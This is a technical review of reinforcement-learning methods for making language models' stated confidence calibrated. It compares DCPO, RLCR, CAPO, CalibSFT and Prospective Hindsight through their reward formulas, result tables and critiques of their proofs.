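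The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then a confidence $q_i$. The reasoning and answer earn a reward $R_i$ of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The confidence has its own target $t_i$ and its own reward:

$$t_i=\lambda\,\bar R+(1-\lambda)\,R_i,\qquad r_i^{\text{conf}}=-\,|q_i-t_i|$$

Here $\bar R$ is the share of correct solutions in the group. With $\lambda=0.5$, the default, and six correct solutions out of eight, the target is 0.875 for each correct solution and 0.375 for each wrong one. The group's share is less noisy than a single verdict because its variance shrinks as the group grows. The individual verdict trains the model to distinguish between solutions to the same problem.

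DCPO then computes two GRPO advantages for each response. It uses the correctness advantage to adjust the probabilities of only the reasoning and answer tokens, and the confidence advantage to adjust those of only the confidence tokens. Ma and colleagues call this masking the gradient. Masking separates the two rewards, but the same network weights still produce both kinds of token, so the two skills are not separate.

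These are the results for Qwen3-8B, with separate training runs for mathematics and programming:

| Test | DCPO accuracy | ECE, RLCR | ECE, DCPO | AUROC, RLCR | AUROC, DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.2% | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.782 | 0.861 |
| AIME 2024 | 41.6% | 0.224 | 0.188 | 0.823 | 0.914 |
| AIME 2025 | 28.3% | 0.134 | 0.130 | 0.621 | 0.951 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 31.4% | 0.231 | 0.223 | 0.785 | 0.796 |
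| LiveCodeBench v6 | 28.3% | 0.290 | 0.267 | 0.829 | 0.845 |
| HumanEval+ | 94.7% | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.907 | 0.914 |

DCPO kept GRPO's accuracy. On AIME 2024 it scored 1.6 points above GRPO with the same kind of prompt, and its ECE was 0.188 compared with GRPO's 0.515. On the three programming tests, DCPO and GRPO were each right about 51% of the time, and RLCR 48%.

But DCPO was barely better calibrated than RLCR. Over the five mathematics tests, its average ECE was 0.128 and RLCR's was 0.139, and the two were also close with Qwen3-14B and Llama. Separating the rewards mainly improved accuracy (60.8% against 56.5%) and, in mathematics, ranking.

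Neither advantage appeared in Wang and colleagues' comparison. DCPO averaged 64.7% on their mathematics tests, slightly less than RLCR, and its AUROC was 0.782, compared with RLCR's 0.824. Its ECE was a little better than RLCR's on mathematics and a little worse on eight tests of factual knowledge, reading and logic. If RLCR doesn't reduce accuracy, there is little accuracy to recover by separating the rewards.

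Ma and colleagues also removed or changed parts of DCPO one at a time. These are averages over their five mathematics tests:

| Version of DCPO | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Individual verdicts only ($\lambda=0$) | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| $\lambda=0.25$ | 59.4% | 0.130 |
| Full method ($\lambda=0.5$) | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| $\lambda=0.75$ | 61.1% | 0.167 |
| Group accuracy only ($\lambda=1$) | 60.5% | 0.209 |
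| Rewards not separated | 57.3% | 0.258 |
| Off-policy calibration | 56.3% | 0.223 |

They conclude from the sixth row that separating the rewards is essential. But RLCR doesn't separate them either, and its ECE was only 0.139, so something besides the shared reward must have made the version in the sixth row so badly calibrated.

In the first three rows, accuracy changed by 2.1 points as $\lambda$ varied, even though $\lambda$ changes only the confidence target and shouldn't affect the answers if the two are fully separated. Either the confidence training still influences the reasoning through the shared weights, or two points is within the normal variation between runs. If it is normal variation, chance could also account for a good part of the four-point gap between DCPO and RLCR.

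### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues explain RLCR's losses by proving that, for an overconfident model, the direction that improves accuracy fastest points away from the direction that improves calibration. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy on a problem and $c$ its average confidence over possible solutions. Each solution has a correctness $R$ of 0 or 1 and a confidence $\varphi$. They measure calibration as the negative of a loss that compares $c$ with $a$.

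They compare the two directions using an inner product, which is positive if the directions agree and negative if they conflict. In the version they use, the inner product of the gradients of two averages equals the covariance of the quantities being averaged, so the inner product of the accuracy and confidence gradients is $\mathrm{Cov}(R,\varphi)$. They assume the model is more confident in its correct solutions, which makes this covariance positive. An overconfident model has to lower $c$ to become better calibrated, so they conclude that improving calibration works against accuracy.

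However, the loss depends on accuracy too. Ma and colleagues define its target as the model's current accuracy, which changes as the model learns. In the detailed proof, they differentiate only the confidence and treat the target as fixed, citing an "Assumption 3" that doesn't appear in their list of assumptions. With the squared loss $(c-a)^2$ and both parts differentiated, the product is

$$-2(c-a)\big[\mathrm{Cov}(R,\varphi)-\mathrm{Var}(R)\big]$$

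Since $R$ is 0 or 1, the covariance equals $\mathrm{Var}(R)\,D$, where $D$ is the average confidence in correct solutions minus the average in wrong ones. The product becomes

$$2(c-a)\,\mathrm{Var}(R)\,(1-D)$$

Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so $D$ can't exceed 1. For an overconfident model, $c-a$ is positive, so the product is never negative and the two goals don't conflict.

For example, suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and its confidence is 0.95 when it is right and 0.85 when it is wrong. Its average confidence is 0.90, so it is overconfident by 0.40. If training moves one percentage point of probability from wrong solutions to correct ones, accuracy rises by 0.01 and average confidence by only 0.001, so the gap shrinks to 0.391. The proof counts the small rise in confidence as harm and omits the larger rise in accuracy. The corrected result also fits the GRPO experiments,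 in which ECE usually fell because accuracy rose faster than confidence.

RLCR scores each solution separately, so this average-based argument doesn't describe it exactly. At a confidence of $q$, its calibration term alone gives a correct answer $2q-1$ more reward than a wrong one. This term favors wrong answers only when confidence is below 0.5, and even then the correctness reward outweighs it. Any conflict would therefore arise on problems where the model has already learned to report low confidence, not where it is overconfident.

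### A reward that favors exaggeration

DCPO's confidence reward has a different theoretical weakness because it uses absolute error, which isn't a proper scoring rule. Ma and colleagues' proof that separate training leads to the right average confidence assumes a strictly proper one. Expected absolute error is lowest when the model reports the median of the possible targets, whereas expected squared error is lowest at their mean.

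Suppose a model can't tell its right solutions to a problem from its wrong ones, so it has to state the same confidence for all of them. With $\lambda=0.5$, the best values are:

| True success rate | Target if right | Target if wrong | Best confidence, absolute error | Best confidence, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

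When the model's success rate on a problem is 0.7, stating a confidence of 0.85 gives an average error of 0.15, while stating the true rate of 0.70 gives 0.21. DCPO thus rewards overconfidence on problems that the model usually solves and underconfidence on the others. The gap between the rewarded confidence and the success rate is largest, at nearly 0.25, when the success rate is close to 0.5.

This distortion probably isn't DCPO's main source of error, though. Using group accuracy alone removes it, because every solution in the group then has the same target. That version had the lowest ECE on MATH-500 (0.038) but was poorly calibrated on AIME 2024 (0.330) and AIME 2025 (0.433). It seems to have learned success rates that fit problems like those in training but were much too high for harder ones. A squared-error version of DCPO would be an easy improvement to test, but the ablations don't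 include one.

### Training correct solutions to rank higher

Another approach is to include confidence in the training of the answer. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAPO, a method that measures confidence in a solution by the average log-probability of its tokens. CAPO trains the model to have higher confidence in correct solutions than in wrong solutions to the same problem.

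They start by asking what GRPO does to this ranking. Let $s$ be a solution's average log-probability. For a given set of samples, and without the division by the standard deviation, a GRPO update follows the gradient of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s_1-s_2)(R_1-R_2)\big]$$

where the expectation runs over pairs of solutions to one problem. A pair contributes only if one solution is right and the other wrong, and it then contributes the amount by which the right one leads. This works as a substitute, or surrogate, for the true goal of ranking every pair correctly. But it is an inconsistent surrogate, meaning that improving it as far as possible doesn't guarantee the best ranking. One very large lead can make up for another pair in the wrong order.

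CAPO instead minimizes a logistic loss on each lead $t$, which is $\log(1+e^{-t/\tau})$. This surrogate is consistent. Suppose two correct solutions compete with one wrong solution, and $\tau=0.5$:

| Leads over the wrong solution | Total lead (higher is better for GRPO) | Pairs in the right order | CAPO's loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.9 and −0.3 | 0.6 | 1 of 2 | 1.19 |
| +0.2 and +0.2 | 0.4 | 2 of 2 | 1.03 |

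The first row scores better under GRPO's objective, and the second scores better under CAPO's. In GRPO, all correct solutions in a group have the same advantage. In CAPO, a correct solution gets a larger weight the further it trails the wrong ones. A correct solution that trails by 0.3 gets a weight of 0.65, while one that leads by 0.9 gets 0.14.

The argument shows that GRPO isn't guaranteed to improve the ranking, but it doesn't show that GRPO must make it worse, although the CAPO paper calls the misalignment inevitable. In Ma and colleagues' programming experiment, GRPO raised AUROC on all three tests. The CAPO paper suggests that the decline it reports in mathematics occurs because GRPO overfits easy samples and raises the probabilities of right and wrong solutions together.

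During training, CAPO also skips correct solutions to which the original model assigns very low probability, since these may be lucky guesses, and wrong solutions to which it assigns very high probability, since these may be nearly correct. Without this filter, accuracy stalled or declined. But the filter also leaves fluent, predictable mistakes unpenalized, and some of these are the confident errors that CAPO is meant to reduce.

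The team trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on 20,000 problems. They computed AUROC separately for each problem and averaged the results, so confidence that only tracks a problem's difficulty doesn't raise the score. On AIME 2025, CAPO reached 0.78 with the smaller model and 0.79 with the larger, compared with 0.63 and 0.54 for GRPO. CAPO's accuracy on six mathematics tests was similar to or better than GRPO's.

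As expected, this kind of ranking helped in choosing among several solutions to one problem. With answers selected by confidence, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 38.3% on AIME 2024 and 2025 when trained with CAPO and 33.3% when trained with GRPO, a difference of three problems out of 60. Models trained with CAPO were also more accurate than those trained with GRPO when both could decline the questions they were least confident about.

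CAPO's confidence score isn't a calibrated probability of being right, so the team measured only ranking.

CCGSPG, a 2025 method by Liu, Wang and Xu, also adjusts GRPO's objective according to token probabilities. Ma and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-8B. Its average AUROC was 0.815, compared with 0.749 for GRPO's sequence probability, but its accuracy was 57.6%, lower than GRPO's 60.4%. Its ECE of 0.230 was well above RLCR's and DCPO's, though those two methods use stated confidence.

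### Teaching a wider range of confidence first

Wang and colleagues found no accuracy loss under RLCR, but they see a different problem with calibration rewards. Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model tries, and before this training, models state only a few high values. In three small models, including Qwen3-8B, fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers showed the same pattern.

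Rare confidence values gain probability slowly, as rare solution paths do, because the gradient for each value is its probability times the amount by which its expected reward exceeds the average. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being correct, and the model states 0.95 in 98% of samples and 0.30 in the other 2%. The gradient towards 0.30 is 0.008. If the model stated each value half the time, the gradient would be 0.106, about thirteen times larger. The correct value gains probability in both cases, but so slowly in the first that a short training run may end before it becomes the more likely one.

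Their RLCR model shows the effect. Its accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning:

1. Sample 50 solutions to each of about 37,000 mathematics problems from the original model.
2. Give each solution a confidence target halfway between the problem's success rate and the solution's own correctness.
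3. Replace the confidence that the model stated with this target.
4. Select equal numbers of examples for each of the 100 possible targets, which gives 34,900 examples in total.
5. Fine-tune on the confidence in all the examples, but on the reasoning and answer only where the answer is correct.

The last step lets the model learn from mistakes without learning to repeat them. The equal selection is necessary because 61% of the original targets were exactly 0 or 1.

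The targets are the same mixture that DCPO uses. Wang and colleagues prove that, with this mixture, the true success rate is still the best confidence under a proper scoring rule. But the fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the target as text, without applying such a rule to the number. If a problem has a success rate of 0.7 and the model can't judge individual solutions, it will learn to write 0.85 in 70% of responses and 0.35 in the rest. Each stated number is wrong even though they average 0.7, and the ECE on such problems would be 0.21.

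Equal selection also distorts the mix of correct and wrong examples. Targets run from 0.51 to 1 for correct solutions and from 0 to 0.49 for wrong ones, so exactly half the examples are correct, whatever the model's real accuracy. This may be why CalibSFT alone raised ECE from 0.034 to 0.306 on the easy GSM8K problems, where the model was right 95% of the time but its confidence averaged only about 0.64.

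As preparation for reinforcement learning, however, CalibSFT worked well. Wang and colleagues tried it with five methods on Qwen3-8B. Besides RLCR and DCPO, these include ReDoubt, which first trains accuracy and then trains only the confidence, and CoCA, which asks for the confidence before the answer. The fifth, C3RL, adds rewards based on reference accuracy. Each cell gives the result without CalibSFT, then with it:

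| Method | Mathematics, accuracy | Mathematics, ECE | Mathematics, AUROC | Other tests, ECE | Other tests, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 65.3% → 67.2% | 0.145 → 0.086 | 0.824 → 0.863 | 0.312 → 0.182 | 0.694 → 0.713 |
| DCPO | 64.7% → 64.8% | 0.122 → 0.104 | 0.782 → 0.851 | 0.324 → 0.173 | 0.681 → 0.728 |
| ReDoubt | 65.6% → 67.6% | 0.169 → 0.143 | 0.811 → 0.870 | 0.240 → 0.189 | 0.699 → 0.739 |
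| CoCA | 63.6% → 65.1% | 0.200 → 0.185 | 0.807 → 0.856 | 0.241 → 0.189 | 0.668 → 0.712 |
| C3RL | 65.6% → 66.2% | 0.281 → 0.144 | 0.684 → 0.797 | 0.480 → 0.174 | 0.622 → 0.630 |

Every average improved. ReDoubt also trains confidence separately from accuracy, but at different times instead of on different tokens, and it also kept its accuracy. Its ECE outside mathematics was lower than RLCR's or DCPO's when none of the three had CalibSFT.

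CalibSFT lowered ECE on average, but only in 61 of the 80 combinations of method and test. With DCPO, it lowered ECE from 0.291 to 0.088 on MinervaMath but raised it from 0.023 to 0.136 on the reading test DROP. DCPO's low ECE on DROP without CalibSFT was partly a coincidence, because its confidence happened to be near its accuracy of 83% while its AUROC was only 0.593. CalibSFT raised the AUROC to 0.759.

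Outside mathematics, the remaining confidence isn't very informative. RLCR's average Brier score there fell from 0.311 to 0.232, which is only slightly better than the 0.248 it would get by always giving its average accuracy as its confidence.

Wang and colleagues also present evidence that models trained with the original methods fail to learn which answers are wrong. During training with RLCR, CoCA and DCPO, AUROC fell from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68 while ECE improved. But on the mathematics tests, RLCR training raised AUROC from 0.719 to 0.824. It would explain the contrast if the training curves come from the selected problems, which the model solves only some of the time. Those exclude very easy and very hard problems, where right and wrong answers are easiest to tell apart.

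The extra stage requires about 1.85 million sampled solutions, while the reinforcement learning runs used around 600 batches of new solutions, or about 300,000 solutions if each batch had 64 problems with eight attempts each. Some of the improvement might therefore come from the additional training, and a longer RLCR run would be a useful comparison.

CalibSFT also helped a smaller model from another developer, Google's Gemma4-E2B. Over six tests, it lowered RLCR's average ECE from 0.234 to 0.125 and raised AUROC from 0.705 to 0.740. It helped with four ways of writing confidence, including whole numbers from 0 to 9 and the words low, medium and high, but it reduced mathematics ECE most with two-decimal probabilities.

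### Giving more weight to surprises

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Hindsight*, avoid a calibration reward altogether. After the model produces a solution, but before the checker marks it, they ask the same model whether the solution will succeed. It can predict success, predict failure or say that it is uncertain. A solution counts as a surprise if the model predicted success and was wrong, or predicted failure and was right. Training then multiplies the ordinary loss by a weight:

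$$\ell_{\text{new}}=(1+\alpha\,\xi)\,\ell_{\text{base}}$$

where $\xi$ is 1 for a surprise and 0 otherwise. With the default $\alpha=1$, surprising solutions count double. A failure that the model expected to be a success thus loses more probability than a failure it foresaw.

The method does not reward the prediction itself. It mainly changes which solutions the model writes, and the predictions change only because they depend on the same weights. Zhang and colleagues analyze why this should improve calibration, but they present the analysis as motivation, not a guarantee.

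They first tested it by adding it to SDPO, the self-distillation method, with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Their main measure is the overconfident-failure rate, the share of predicted successes that fail. "Random" doubles the weight of randomly chosen solutions, and "failures only" doubles the weight of every wrong solution. The last two columns are averages over the final five training steps.

| Task | Method | Average accuracy | Overconfident-failure rate | Surprises |
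|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | SDPO | 63.0% | 34.2% | 35.2% |
| | Random | 65.4% | 33.3% | 35.3% |
| | Failures only | 65.1% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| | Prospective Hindsight, $\alpha=1$ | 64.0% | 23.9% | 21.1% |
| Tool use | SDPO | 57.7% | 40.7% | 41.6% |
| | Random | 58.2% | 36.3% | 36.2% |
| | Failures only | 58.1% | 39.3% | 39.2% |
| | Prospective Hindsight, $\alpha=1$ | 58.2% | 33.6% | 33.5% |

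On science questions, giving more weight to all failures did nearly as well as giving more weight to surprises, so the model's predictions added little. The predictions mattered more for tool use, where giving more weight to all failures barely improved on SDPO. Random weighting matched or exceeded the accuracy of Prospective Hindsight in both tasks, so the small accuracy gains don't depend on the predictions.

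The overconfident-failure rate is a weak measure of self-knowledge. If a model always predicts success, this rate equals its failure rate, so it falls whenever the model gets better at the task. The model rarely predicted failure at any point in the science run, so much of the drop from 34.2% to 23.9% may reflect fewer failures on the training problems rather than better self-knowledge. ECE, the Brier score or AUROC on new problems would separate these two effects better, but Zhang and colleagues' main results don't include them.

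The overconfident-failure rate can also improve if a model stops predicting success. This happened in a second set of experiments, in which the model acted as a simulated user's personal assistant over several turns and another language model judged its work. With GRPO and $\alpha=2$, the rate fell from 5.3% to 2.5%, the lowest in that group, because the model had started predicting failure almost every time.

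With $\alpha=1$, the assistant results were better. The overconfident-failure rate fell from 5.3% to 3.1% under GRPO, from 15.9% to 2.6% under distillation, and from 10.0% to 6.8% with the two combined. The average task score rose by 7.2, 15.3 and 3.9 points, respectively. The model's main error here was underconfidence, meaning it expected to fail and then succeeded. The method gives extra weight to both kinds of error, so it needed no change for this task.

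Zhang and colleagues argue that their method avoids the trade-off between accuracy and calibration seen with calibration rewards, but their main experiments don't compare it with RLCR or DCPO. They repeated the comparison with SDPO on gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, and report gains in accuracy and calibration at least comparable to those in the smaller model.
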